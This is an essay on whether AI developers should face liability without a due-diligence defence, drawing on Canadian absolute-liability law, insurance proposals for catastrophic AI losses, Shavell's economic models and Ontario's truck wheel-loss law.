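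In the testimony on openparliament.ca, the government said it was removing the defence for efficiency, not to make companies more careful. Efficiency is a good reason to skip a trial when $25,000 is at stake, but a poor one when the amount is $25 million.

### Does Canada always limit the sum?

In all these schemes, Canada has removed the defence of care and limited what the company can lose. Ontario does the same for wheels that come off trucks, with a maximum fine of $50,000. Bill C-34 is consistent with this trade-off, since it keeps the defence but sets much larger penalties.

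The pattern is weaker than it first appears because the environmental Act limits only the penalty for each violation. Section 12 counts every day of a continuing violation separately, so a company whose leak lasted sixty days could owe $1.5 million. Once regulations bring certain greenhouse gas limits into the scheme, section 12.1 also makes every excess tonne for which a company fails to compensate a separate violation. At the maximum rate, the company would owe $250 million for 10,000 tonnes, with no defence of due diligence.

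There are also Canadian compensation rules with no limit. British Columbia makes those responsible for a contaminated site "absolutely" liable for cleanup costs, with some exemptions but no maximum. In Ontario, the owner of a dog that bites someone must pay for the injury however careful the owner was, and the statute sets no maximum.

Canadian law has no general principle that liability without fault must have a limit. Legislatures have imposed limits to keep punishment without fault mild and, separately, to keep huge risks insurable. The first reason counts against the ARCH Act's civil penalties, which are far from mild. The second applies to compensation, where a limit protects the company at the victims' expense and so needs a stronger justification.

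### Trout's proposal for AI

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, uses nuclear power as his model. He would make frontier developers liable without fault for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the involvement of a biological or nuclear weapon, or harm to critical infrastructure. Developers could still argue that the claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage, but they would lose most other defences. Ordinary negligence and product liability law could continue to govern everyday harms.

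Liability would be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer. Trout argues that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than the businesses that use their models, and that this advantage grows as models become more autonomous. Exclusive liability also reduces litigation and lets insurers commit more money, because one accident cannot lead to claims against a dozen other companies they insure.

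Trout's rule is harder to defend for AI than for reactors. A nuclear plant has one licensed operator, which controls everything on the site. Control over an AI system may be split between the company that trained it, another that modified it and a third that connected it to a hospital's computers. If the hospital's contractor switched off the safeguards, the rule would make the developer pay and exempt the contractor from liability. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) also anticipates disputes over what counts as an AI incident and how much cover each kind should require. Inspectors can measure radiation and trace it to a site, but they may never agree on whether a model's advice made a blackout worse.

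Developers would have to buy insurance for these events, and Trout gives several reasons for requiring it. A company that could not pay for a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent one, a problem economists call being judgment-proof. The developers that most underestimate the danger may also be the ones that succeed, because they build faster and spend less on precautions. A premium would make these companies pay now for a risk they might otherwise ignore. Compulsory insurance would also stop the safest developers from opting out and leaving insurers with only the worst risks.

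Trout would cap liability well above what he expects developers to be able to pay on their own. He suggests that raising the cap far beyond a figure such as US$200 billion would make developers build less without making them more careful, but he does not derive that figure. His plan resembles the nuclear regime in structure, but US$200 billion is about 280 times Canada's nuclear limit at recent exchange rates.

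### When insurers reduce risk and when they only spread it

Insurance can make accidents more likely, because a company that will not bear a loss has less reason to prevent it. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it. Insurers can charge dangerous companies more, make them pay the first part of each claim, inspect them, and refuse to cover those that ignore safety rules. They sometimes also fund safety research or lobby for stricter regulation. Insurance reduces risk, rather than just spreading its cost, only if these efforts prevent more harm than the moral hazard causes.

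Trout expects insurers to add little where a company already has reasons to be careful, for example because customers will leave if its chatbot gives them bad tax advice. He sees more scope for insurers in catastrophes that mainly hurt people who are not customers, because the market punishes companies less reliably for these and managers can easily dismiss them as improbable. However, insurers that compete for business may charge too little, accept paperwork as proof of safety, or even help clients hide information that could be used in court.

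Trout prefers a single specialised insurer that would cover a few leading developers against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally it would be a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers. Members of a mutual pay for one another's disasters, so each has a reason to demand that the others be careful. Trout would bar developers from meeting the insurance requirement through an insurer they own alone, since that would just move money within the same company. He thinks a broad requirement covering routine risks would work less well.

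He draws his most striking evidence from American nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share good practice, and a mutual insurer requires its members to join. In one case, the institute showed a utility's board and the federal regulator warnings that the utility had ignored, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

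That case is good evidence that an industry body can discipline its members, but weaker evidence that insurance can do so alone. The institute could take its warnings to a regulator with power over the plant, and Trout acknowledges that the threat of government action helped self-regulation to work. An AI mutual without such a regulator behind it would have less leverage. It could cancel a developer's policy, but that would stop the developer only if the law prohibited training or releasing models without cover. Trout himself says that insurance cannot fully replace regulation. (His employer did not pay for the research, though it would presumably gain from a larger market for AI insurance.)

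### What insurers cover now

Insurers currently offer frontier developers far less cover than Trout's plan would need. OpenAI has bought perhaps US$300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to Semafor, though people familiar with the policy disagree about the figure. Even $300 million would be only about 0.15% of a $200 billion cap.

In its October 2026 IPO filing, Anthropic warned investors that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) adds that insurance did not fully pay for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. EconoFact notes that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to cover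 their own claims.

Insurers have little past data from which to price a large AI loss. They also fear that many claims will arrive together, because a flaw in a popular model, unlike a fire in one factory, could hurt thousands of businesses on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, OpenAI's insurance broker, told the Financial Times in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* that insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover model providers.

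Businesses that merely use AI are losing cover as well. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers preparing to exclude AI risks. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, often without clients noticing. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) treats the retreat as a problem that government should help to fix. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes specialist insurers and start-ups starting to offer the cover that large companies exclude.

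A legislature that copied the nuclear regime would therefore have to choose between a cap that insurers will cover today, which is trivial beside the damage from a catastrophe, and one high enough to matter, which nobody would insure. The United States at first faced a similar problem with nuclear power, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes its limit as the most insurance available to the industry. American reactor operators now buy a first layer of private insurance, and if an accident exceeds it, every operator in the country must contribute to a second, much larger layer. A similar pool for AI would have only a handful of members, though they are very rich.

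In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) would have the state cover the remaining losses, noting that governments have long acted as insurers of last resort, for example by reinsuring terrorism risks and indemnifying nuclear operators. Victims would then be paid, but taxpayers would be subsidising the risk unless the government charged developers a realistic premium.

### Who pays above the limit

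Opponents of Canada's nuclear limit made this objection in 2014. François Choquette, an opposition MP, put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at $250 billion and asked who would pay the other $249 billion if a similar disaster happened in Canada. A government MP, Patricia Davidson, replied that the Japanese government had been forced to bail out its operator. If the damage exceeded the limit, she explained, the minister would have to give Parliament an estimate of it, and Parliament could then consider further compensation. The Act does not guarantee any compensation above the limit.

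Davidson's reply is persuasive. Japan had unlimited liability and the public still paid, because victims owed $250 billion can collect only what the company has. Trout makes the same point about AI, and adds that victims may do better under capped liability backed by insurance than under unlimited liability with no money to back it.

But the reply works only for losses beyond what the company could have paid. Suppose a developer with $100 billion causes $50 billion of damage. A cap of $1 billion would leave the public to bear $49 billion that the developer could have paid. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had US$131 billion on hand, so a limit the size of Canada's would put less than 1% of its cash at risk. Trout avoids this problem by setting his cap above the developer's own means, though these companies have grown since 2024 and his $200 billion cap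 may already be too low.

A developer that has cash today may not have it when a claim arrives. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and if a disaster bankrupted the company, its suppliers would compete with the victims for what was left. This is a strong argument for making developers set money aside or buy insurance, but a legislature can do that without capping liability. It could require proof that a developer could pay, say, $20 billion and still hold the developer liable for everything above that. Germany and Japan do this with nuclear operators, combining compulsory cover with unlimited liability.

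Trout objects that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap on liability. They would be if the law required insurance for the whole of an unlimited liability, but an insurer's exposure depends on the limit in its policy, so it can sell $20 billion of cover to a company that might owe $200 billion. His argument about lost benefits, which Ramakrishnan also makes, is a better one for a cap, though those losses are as hard to measure for catastrophes as for everyday harms.

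Any fixed sum also goes out of date. Canada's limit on nuclear liability stood at $75 million for four decades before the current Act replaced it in 2017. A government review in 2022 found that inflation justified raising the new limit to $1.1 billion, but the government did not raise it because it had done so only two years earlier. AI developers' wealth changes far faster than prices, so a legislature that wanted a cap would do better to tie it to the developer's assets or revenue than to set a fixed sum by statute and review it every five years.

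## Would removing the defence raise spending on safety? What the economics predicts

Dickson doubted in 1978 that people who already take every reasonable precaution would take more if care were no defence. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gave him some support with an economic model comparing a rule that makes people pay for all the harm they cause with one that makes them pay only if they were careless. In the model, both rules produce the same precautions if courts judge care accurately and everyone can pay, but the rules differ in how much of the dangerous activity people do.

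The model deals with compensation, and damages equal the harm. It leaves out legal costs and assumes that people care only about average gains and losses. The court always knows the truth, so it makes no difference who has to prove care.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could cause an accident costing other people $10 billion. The developer can spend nothing on safety or choose one of three programmes. All the figures are invented.

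| Spending on safety | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | $200 million | $200 million |
| $60 million | 1% | $100 million | $160 million |
| $100 million | 0.5% | $50 million | $150 million |
| $160 million | 0.3% | $30 million | $190 million |

The $100 million programme is best for society. The dearest one costs another $60 million and prevents only $20 million of expected harm.

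Without the defence, the developer bears everything in the last column, so it chooses the $100 million programme. If it has the defence and the court requires that same programme, the developer will still choose it, because spending $100 million frees it from damages, while spending only $60 million also exposes it to $100 million in expected damages. Removing the defence would therefore cost this developer $50 million in expected damages without making its model safer, much as Dickson supposed.

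### How much, as well as how carefully

A developer's care level is the precautions it takes with each model. Its activity level is how many models it trains, how many people it lets use them and how many copies it runs as agents. Shavell illustrates the difference with driving. Under a negligence rule, a careful driver never has to pay for accidents, so he drives even when he has little reason to, though every extra mile adds to the danger for pedestrians. If he had to pay for every accident, he would make only the trips that were worth more to him than the risk.

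Suppose the developer could release three models like the one in the example. Before paying for safety or damages, it would earn $400 million from the first, $200 million from the second and $120 million from the third. With the defence, each release costs it $100 million, so it releases all three. Without the defence, each costs $150 million, so it releases only the first two. It is equally careful with each model under both rules, but total expected harm falls from $150 million to $100 million. The public gains unless the third model would have given other people more than $30 million in benefits that the developer could not charge for.

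Higher prices can have the same effect. In Shavell's taxi example, companies that must pay for every accident add the expected damages to the fare, so people take fewer rides.

Weil similarly complains that courts never ask whether the SUV driver's trip was worth the danger. Ramakrishnan replies that the line between activity and care depends partly on description, since releasing a dangerous model could be called either too much activity or too little care. He argues that courts overlook a truck driver's scenic detour because society tolerates it, but society does not similarly tolerate a company that releases a model despite a significant risk of harm. He looked for lawsuits in which an AI developer argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour, and found none. The developers all argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

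He is probably right about a model that is plainly too dangerous to release, but smaller decisions are harder for a court to judge. A jury is unlikely to find that a developer should have run two million copies of an agent instead of three million, even though the extra million copies add to the risk, just as the driver's extra miles do.

Removing the defence has a drawback when victims can also reduce the danger, because people who expect full compensation have less reason to avoid situations that expose them to harm. Shavell proved that no rule based on care and harm can make both sides choose the right amount of activity, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. This matters for a business that could have given an AI agent control of fewer of its accounts, but much less for people caught in a blackout or an epidemic, who could have done little to avoid it.

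### When courts demand too little

A court has to judge the developer's precautions only if the defence is available. It must then work out which precautions were worth taking and find out what the developer actually did, as Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents*. Suppose the court can recognise and demand only the $60 million programme. A developer with the defence will spend $60 million, because spending another $40 million would bring it no legal benefit. A developer without the defence will still spend $100 million, because that reduces its total expected cost from $160 million to $150 million. In this example, removing the defence halves the chance of an accident.

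This is the best economic argument for removal, and it fits AI well. Shavell notes that negligence works poorly for any behaviour that is hard to write into a standard of care, such as research and development. If the extra $40 million would pay for research into a new safeguard, the developer has a legal reason to fund it only when it would be liable for accidents despite taking reasonable care.

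A court that demands too much care does less damage in this example. If it required the $160 million programme, the developer would do better to spend $100 million and accept liability, at an expected total cost of $150 million. The developer would then behave as if the defence did not exist.

Courts may also be unpredictable. Suppose a developer expects a 40% chance of losing in court after an accident if it spends $60 million on safety, and a 10% chance if it spends $100 million. Including expected damages, the cheaper programme costs $100 million and the better one $105 million, so the developer chooses the cheaper one. If the chance of losing with the cheaper programme rose to 60%, its total cost would be $120 million and the developer would choose the better one.

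Uncertainty can also increase spending. Shavell cites work by Craswell and Calfee showing that people may take excessive care to avoid being mistakenly found negligent. Some of the extra money may go on paperwork. Suppose the developer already spends $100 million on safety. Spending another $10 million on documentation that prevents no accidents would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of losing in court from 30% to 5%.

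### When the developer cannot pay

Removing the defence may not raise spending on safety if the developer cannot pay for all the harm. Suppose it can pay only $5.5 billion before going bankrupt. Without the defence, spending nothing on safety costs it $110 million on average, because it has a 2% chance of losing $5.5 billion. Including expected liability, the $60 million programme costs $115 million and the $100 million programme costs $127.5 million, so the developer spends nothing.

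With an accurate defence, the $100 million programme is the developer's cheapest choice, because it removes all liability and so brings the total cost to $100 million. Removing the defence would therefore raise the chance of an accident from 0.5% to 2%.

Shavell (1986) proved a general version of this result in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A company can lose no more than its assets, so it has too little reason to prevent harm that would exceed them. The defence strengthens the incentive because a company that takes adequate precautions never has to pay, whereas without the defence precautions only make having to pay less likely. The poorest companies take too little care under either rule, but companies with somewhat more assets take full care only if the defence is available.

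In the example, the developer's spending depends on its wealth and on the court:

| Most the developer can pay | Spending without the defence | Spending with the defence, if the court demands $100 million | Spending with the defence, if the court demands $60 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $5.5 billion | Nothing | $100 million | $60 million |
| $7 billion | $60 million | $100 million | $60 million |
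| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $60 million |

If the court sets the standard of care too low, removing the defence raises safety spending only when the developer can pay more than $8 billion, or 80% of the harm. If the developer can pay between $3 billion and $6 billion, removal cuts its spending from $60 million to zero. The thresholds depend on the invented figures, but the pattern can hold even if the court sets the wrong standard.

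If the developer has only $5.5 billion to lose, removing the defence would also no longer deter it from releasing its third model. The developer would earn $120 million from the release, more than the $110 million in expected costs, and it would take no precautions. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

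Later work disputes how general his result is. He assumed that precautions take effort, but a developer's precautions mostly cost money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when precautions cost money, companies take more care without the defence than with it. Trout describes a related effect, identified by the economist T. Randolph Beard. A company heading for bankruptcy would have lost its safety budget to the victims anyway, so precautions cost it less than they seem to. This effect is tiny when accidents are rare. In the example, it saves the developer only $500,000 on the $100 million programme, so spending nothing is still cheapest. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, also find that negligence can produce less care than liability without the defence.

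Ramakrishnan uses the bankruptcy argument to oppose making developers liable for catastrophes however much care they took. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. A $10 million safety programme would cut the chance of this from 2% to 1%, a $50 million programme would cut it to 0.5%, and a $200 million programme to 0.1%. He says a negligence rule would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the two more expensive programmes, depending on how well the court's standard tracked the risk.

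His figures support this for the $50 million programme but not for the $200 million one. Without the defence, the developer would spend $10 million and face $50 million in expected damages, a total of $60 million. It would spend $50 million instead if that freed it from liability. But it would not spend $200 million to avoid a cost of $60 million, even though the $200 million programme is by far the best for society. If the court required that programme, the developer would still spend $10 million and risk the damages, because a defence cannot make a developer spend more than it expects to pay if it is careless.

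A legal limit on damages has the same effect as a developer's lack of money. If a statute capped liability at $1 billion in the original example, a developer without the defence would spend nothing on safety, because it would expect to pay only $20 million in damages if it were careless. Canada's nuclear rule would have this effect. Under the oil rule, which lifts the $1 billion limit for careless companies, a solvent developer facing an accurate court would choose the $100 million programme. It would also expect to pay $5 million in damages for each release, which would restrain its activity slightly.

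Small fines do very little to raise spending on safety, with or without the defence. An absolute liability offence with a maximum fine of $10 million would add at most $200,000 to the expected cost of carelessness, and no developer would buy a $60 million programme to avoid that.

### What developers could pay now

In 2025, Trout asked which developers could survive an unexpected $20 billion bill, roughly the most he thought commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and could clearly pay. He thought many start-ups could not, and was unsure about OpenAI.

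The start-ups' finances have changed quickly since then. Trout put Anthropic's valuation at about $60 billion, less than half the cash the company now has on hand. OpenAI has much more revenue than in 2025 but still loses money. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter was $10.9 billion, on revenue of $10 billion.

The largest developers could therefore pay for a disaster at the ARCH Act's threshold of $1 billion in property damage, and probably for one ten times as large. For disasters of that size, Shavell's bankruptcy result is a weak reason to let these developers keep the defence, and removing it would raise their spending on safety if courts had been requiring too little care. A small developer that released an equally dangerous model might spend less on safety without the defence.

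Nobody could pay for the worst disasters. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Without the defence, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. With the defence, choosing the safer release might help the company win in court and survive, and even a modestly better chance of that would be worth a great deal.

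A company has more to lose than its cash. Trout points out that the simple model ignores the expected future profits that owners also lose in bankruptcy. Microsoft and Alphabet were each worth trillions of dollars on the stock market in 2025, far more than their net assets. Victims of a bankrupt start-up might recover much less than its owners lost, because much of its value lies in know-how and in employees who can leave. The threat of bankruptcy may therefore encourage care even where bankruptcy would not raise enough money to compensate victims.

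Trout came to think that inability to pay was not the main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover an accident.

### Competition, customers and remote disasters

Trout worries more about the race for market share. He cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, or ran them after releasing the models. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers said safety research should have higher priority. The survey records researchers' opinions and does not measure how far spending falls short.

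When developers compete, the defence can make even a solvent developer more careful. Suppose the $100 million programme takes longer than the $60 million one, and the delay would lose the developer $30 million in sales to a rival. Society loses little, because the rival still supplies the customers, but the developer now counts the better programme as costing $130 million. Without the defence, the better programme would cost it $180 million including expected liability, compared with $160 million for the cheaper one, so it chooses the cheaper one. If the defence is available and courts require the better programme, that programme costs the developer only $130 million, because it avoids liability. The cheaper one still costs $160 million, so the developer chooses the better one.

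That advantage depends on how courts set the standard of care. If judges base it on what hurried companies normally do, they may require only $60 million of spending, and the developer will then spend that amount under either rule.

Trout also describes how discoveries in safety research often spread to rivals, so the company that paid for them captures only part of the benefit. Neither rule does much about this problem, because liability makes a developer pay for its own accidents but does not reward it for helping other companies avoid theirs.

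Customers can sometimes give a company a reason to be careful without any lawsuit. In Shavell's example, restaurants would have to keep clean kitchens to attract diners who knew each restaurant's risk of food poisoning. If diners knew only the average risk, a cleaner restaurant could not charge more, and standards would be too low. Business customers can test an AI model for many of the errors that affect them. Trout expects developers to work hard to prevent hallucinations, in which a model presents invented claims as fact, because a company that solved the problem would gain a large advantage.

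People who never bought the product lack customers' influence over how much developers spend on safety. Removing the defence should therefore matter most for harm to strangers and least for everyday failures that customers notice. But developers are least able to pay compensation for the disasters that would hurt the most strangers.

Managers may also underestimate the likelihood of a disaster that has never happened. Trout mentions overconfident founders and investors who want rapid growth. In the example, managers who think an accident is 30% less likely than it is will behave as if the company could pay only $7 billion. They spend $60 million on safety without the defence and $100 million with an accurate defence.

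The result is the same if managers judge the risk correctly but victims can trace only 70% of accidents to the developer. Shavell's remedy is to raise damages to make up for the untraced accidents. In the example, damages would have to rise to about $14.3 billion, which would work only if the developer could pay that much.

The defence may also help the people inside a company who want more precautions. Ramakrishnan notes that a general counsel can tell executives that following or exceeding best practice gives the company some protection from ruin. Without the defence, the lawyer can't make that argument, and engineers and businesspeople may have more say. This seems plausible, because an executive who thinks a disaster is very unlikely may still follow legal advice. But lawyers will mostly recommend what they expect a court to demand, so they are unlikely to recommend new safeguards that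 no court would think to require.

### When developers supply other businesses

Many people use a developer's model through another company's product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one provider supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

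In the basic model, only the businesses pay when the chatbot makes a mistake, such as giving a customer bad legal advice. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because it can charge more for a safer model. But it receives only part of the benefit, so it may invest too little. Competition, however, generally pushes the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

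Tsoy then makes the provider liable too, which can raise or lower investment in safety. If safety training can prevent the accidents, the new liability gives the provider and the businesses more reason to invest. Otherwise, it mainly reduces their profits, which limits what they can invest. In the equations, higher costs also reduce sales, so there is less reason to invest because a safety improvement would protect less use of the model. Accidents need not rise when investment falls, because people also use the model less.

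In simplified form, the incentive to invest depends on the profit margin multiplied by the accident costs that training can reduce. Suppose, with invented figures, that the margin is 50 cents per unit of service and the reducible accident costs are 2 cents, so the product is 100. New liability then adds 1 cent of reducible costs and 5 cents of costs that training cannot reduce. The 5 cents lower the margin to 45, and the product rises to 45 times 3, or 135, so investment rises. If the new liability added only 0.1 cents of reducible costs, the product would be 45 times 2.1, or 94.5, and investment would fall.

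Losing profit may matter less to a frontier developer than to an ordinary company. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent about one and a half times its revenue on research and development in 2024, so investors were paying for much of this spending. They might still invest less if they expected liability to reduce future profits.

Tsoy also considers a law that only moves existing liability from the businesses to the provider. In the model, the provider raises its fees to cover the cost, and safety and profits stay the same. This weakens the safety argument for letting victims sue only the developer, unless the law also makes the developer liable for harm that nobody currently pays for.

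Tsoy's model compares no provider liability with a rule under which the provider pays for accidents however careful it was, so the results do not show what a reasonable-care defence would change. Tsoy also limits the analysis to lower-impact errors that become rarer as developers add safety training data, and excludes catastrophic risks.

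## What happened to safety where the defence was removed

Economic theory alone cannot settle whether removing the defence makes companies more careful. The closest Canadian test is a truck safety law. In July 1997 Ontario made it an absolute liability offence for a wheel to come off a truck or bus on the road, and reported cases fell from 215 that year to 99 the next. But the province made many other changes at about the same time, so removing the defence cannot explain the whole drop. Economists have better-controlled evidence from hazardous industries in the United States, though most of it concerns how much money a company stands to lose rather than whether proof of care should excuse it.

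### Ontario's wheel law

In January 1995 a wheel came off a truck on Highway 401 in southern Ontario, bounced over the guardrail and killed a driver, Angela Worona. Someone had jammed the wheel's fasteners on with an air impact wrench, according to Truck Parts & Service's *Service Bay*. Eight of the fasteners later came loose and two broke. A few weeks after Worona's death, a pair of wheels from a trailer killed another driver, Jamie Tyrell. A coroner's inquest into the two deaths made 31 recommendations. Detached wheels killed two more people around Christmas 1996, and the government introduced the new offence two months later.

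J. J. Keller's *Section 84.1* (2026) gives the text, which applies to buses and to trucks over 4,500 kilograms. If a wheel comes off one of these vehicles on a highway, or off a trailer it is pulling, both the operator and the owner of the vehicle that lost the wheel are guilty. Each faces a fine of $2,000 to $50,000, whether or not the wheel hits anything. Due diligence is no defence. Neither can be imprisoned or put on probation, even for failing to pay the fine. The only exception is for a wheel removed during a roadside repair.

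The Ontario Trucking Association asked legislators to restore the defence. At a hearing in June 1997, recorded in the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *Comprehensive Road Safety Act, 1997* (1997), its president, David Bradley, told legislators about a livestock haulier called Lloyd Hutton Transport. Its driver noticed two flat tyres while unloading and called a tyre company to replace them. He set off again, and within 45 minutes the wheels flew off and hit a van. The police investigated the tyre company, but under the new law the haulier would have been guilty. Another firm, MacKinnon Transport, had twice lost wheels when an axle failed, and the supplier later told the firm that some of the axles might not have been hard enough.

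The two firms had different degrees of control over what went wrong. A haulier can choose its tyre company carefully and stop to check the nuts, and a rule that ignores care gives it a reason to do so even where a court would not have expected it. It has much less control over a manufacturer's steel. The haulier is guilty under the law in both cases, but the law does not cover the person who fitted the wheel. Smith, in *Absolute victory*, quotes Rolf VanderZwaag, also of the trucking association, complaining that installers were "completely insulated from any kind of penalty".

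### The counts, and what else changed

The province's transport ministry collects reports of lost wheels, and trade magazines have published many of the totals. Automotive Fleet's *Why do wheels come off trucks* gives the totals up to 2003, Millian's *Addressing and avoiding wheel-offs* gives those for 2010 and 2011, and Truck News' *We have a problem* gives the later ones. *We have a problem* also reports that no annual total from 1998 to 2012 was higher than 99.

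| Year | Reported wheel losses |
|---|---|
| 1997 | 215 |
| 1998 | 99 |
| 1999 to 2003 | 75 a year on average |
| 2010 | 47 |
| 2011 | 56 |
| 2012 | 97 |
| 2013 | 147 |
| 2014 | 148 |
| 2015 | 127 |

The 1997 figure is a poor baseline. The counts begin that year, so they cannot show whether it was typical, and there is some reason to think it was not. January and February each had about 35 reported losses, together roughly a third of the year's total. Both months came just after the Christmas deaths had put the subject in the news, and more than four months before the law passed. The next winter's peak was about half as high.

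Most of the training for wheel installers also came before the law. Bradley told the committee in June 1997 that about 10,000 people had taken a new course since the previous fall. At a March 1998 hearing on the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *1997 Annual Report, Provincial Auditor* (1998), officials put the number at just over 12,000. The course, which Ontario made compulsory, teaches installers to clean the surfaces where wheel and hub meet and to tighten the nuts with a calibrated wrench. This addresses the main cause of the problem, since 66 of 80 reports of fastener failures between 2000 and 2003 noted a recent repair to the wheel.

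Enforcement was also tightening. Fines for truck safety offences rose in June 1996. Inspectors checked 38,700 commercial vehicles in the 1996/97 fiscal year, up from 15,200 two years earlier, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Commercial Vehicle Safety and Regulation* (1997). From February 1998 the province impounded trucks with critical defects for at least 15 days, and it was hiring 80 more officers. The condition of trucks had begun to improve before the wheel offence existed. In an annual check of randomly chosen vehicles, inspectors ordered 43% off the road in 1995, 39% in 1996 and 33% in June 1997, a month before the law passed. The auditor found that the ministry had limited means of telling whether its safety work was effective.

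Even the new offence combined several changes. Before 1997, prosecutors could charge the owner with running an unsafe vehicle, but that charge allowed a due-diligence defence, and VanderZwaag said the province had trouble proving it. The new law created an offence that prosecutors could prove by showing that a wheel had come off, set a minimum fine and removed the defence. An offence with the same fines that kept the defence might have had much of the same effect. Comparing Ontario with a province that had passed such a law would help test this, but Park notes in *How to prevent wheel separations on trucks and trailers* that most jurisdictions don't track wheel losses as Ontario does.

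Michael Weir, the ministry's director of carrier safety and enforcement, did give the offence some credit. He told legislators in March 1998 that officers had seen fewer defects in wheels and fasteners since the ministry stepped up enforcement and the offence took effect. He gave no figures and did not try to separate the effect of the offence from that of the increased enforcement.

### Why the numbers rose again

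The reported total tripled from 47 in 2010 to 148 in 2014, while absolute liability stayed in force. Changes in reporting probably explain much of the increase. In 2012 the ministry replaced paper reports with electronic ones, which made reporting easier for the provincial police. A ministry adviser told Truck News that it had also asked police forces to report more consistently.

The figures for 2015 suggest that news coverage matters as well. The ministry had counted 82 losses by the end of October. On 6 November a wheel crossed the median near London, Ontario, and killed a driver, and six days later another hit a van carrying six people nearby. The total reached 127 by the end of the year, so monthly reports nearly tripled in November and December. Some of those may have been late reports from earlier months, and cold weather brings more losses, but the pattern is much like that of early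 1997.

If reporting habits can change the count this much, they could also account for part of the fall in 1998. Weir said that year that nobody had to report a lost wheel unless it caused a collision. After July 1997, an operator who voluntarily reported one would have been admitting to an offence for which reasonable care was no defence.

Some of the later rise in reported wheel losses may be real. In 2017 a police sergeant quoted in Truck News' *Ontario wheel losses on the rise* said that better reporting explained part of it, but he thought the true number was growing too. A fall in ministry inspections between 2014 and 2018, reported in the Auditor General of Ontario's *More Oversight of Commercial Vehicles Needed to Improve Road Safety in Ontario* (2019), may have added to the rise. Truck News projected 157 losses for 2016 from the 27 reported by 3 March, but this was probably too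 high because it assumed the winter rate would continue all year.

Deaths are less likely to go unrecorded than lost wheels, so they give the best evidence that the roads became safer. Lost wheels killed four people in the two years before the law. From 1997 to 2011 they killed seven, according to ministry figures in Heavy Duty Trucking. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because Ontario acted after an unusually bad period and deaths would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the offence, the training or the inspections.

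### How much the offence cost a careless operator

More than a decade after the law passed, Truck Parts & Service reported that most fines were close to the $2,000 minimum and that nobody had ever paid the maximum. Although care is no defence, it can still reduce the fine. Truck News' *There's No Escaping It* therefore advises convicted operators to bring their maintenance records to sentencing and show how they train drivers to spot a loose wheel.

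The auditor put the number of commercial vehicles registered in Ontario at 190,000, so the 215 wheel losses in 1997 were about one for every 900 vehicles. If each loss had led to one fine, the average cost per vehicle would have been a little over $2 at the minimum fine and about $57 at the maximum. Those amounts would have made little difference to a fleet manager deciding whether to pay for an extra stop to check the wheel nuts.

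The law may have worked in other ways, such as by putting convictions on a company's safety record. But operators and drivers had stronger reasons to be careful than section 84.1. Park mentions two drivers who are in prison for criminal negligence causing death, an offence that requires fault, after wheels came off their trucks.

### Ryder's wheels

On 30 July 1997, days after the law passed, a truck owned by the rental company Ryder lost a pair of wheels on a highway near Peterborough. The axle had broken, and the whole unit had separated from the truck with the wheels still attached. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Ontario Court Upholds Acquittal Under 'Flying Wheels' Law* (2000) notes that the truck had passed a provincial inspection the day before. The inspection would have been useful evidence of care, but the law did not allow such evidence.

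Ryder argued instead that no wheel had "become detached" in the statute's sense. Two lower courts agreed, and so did the Ontario Court of Appeal in February 2000. The ministry wanted the law read to cover any assembly that included a wheel. Justice John Laskin replied that on this reading an operator would be guilty if its entire trailer came loose, because a trailer has wheels.

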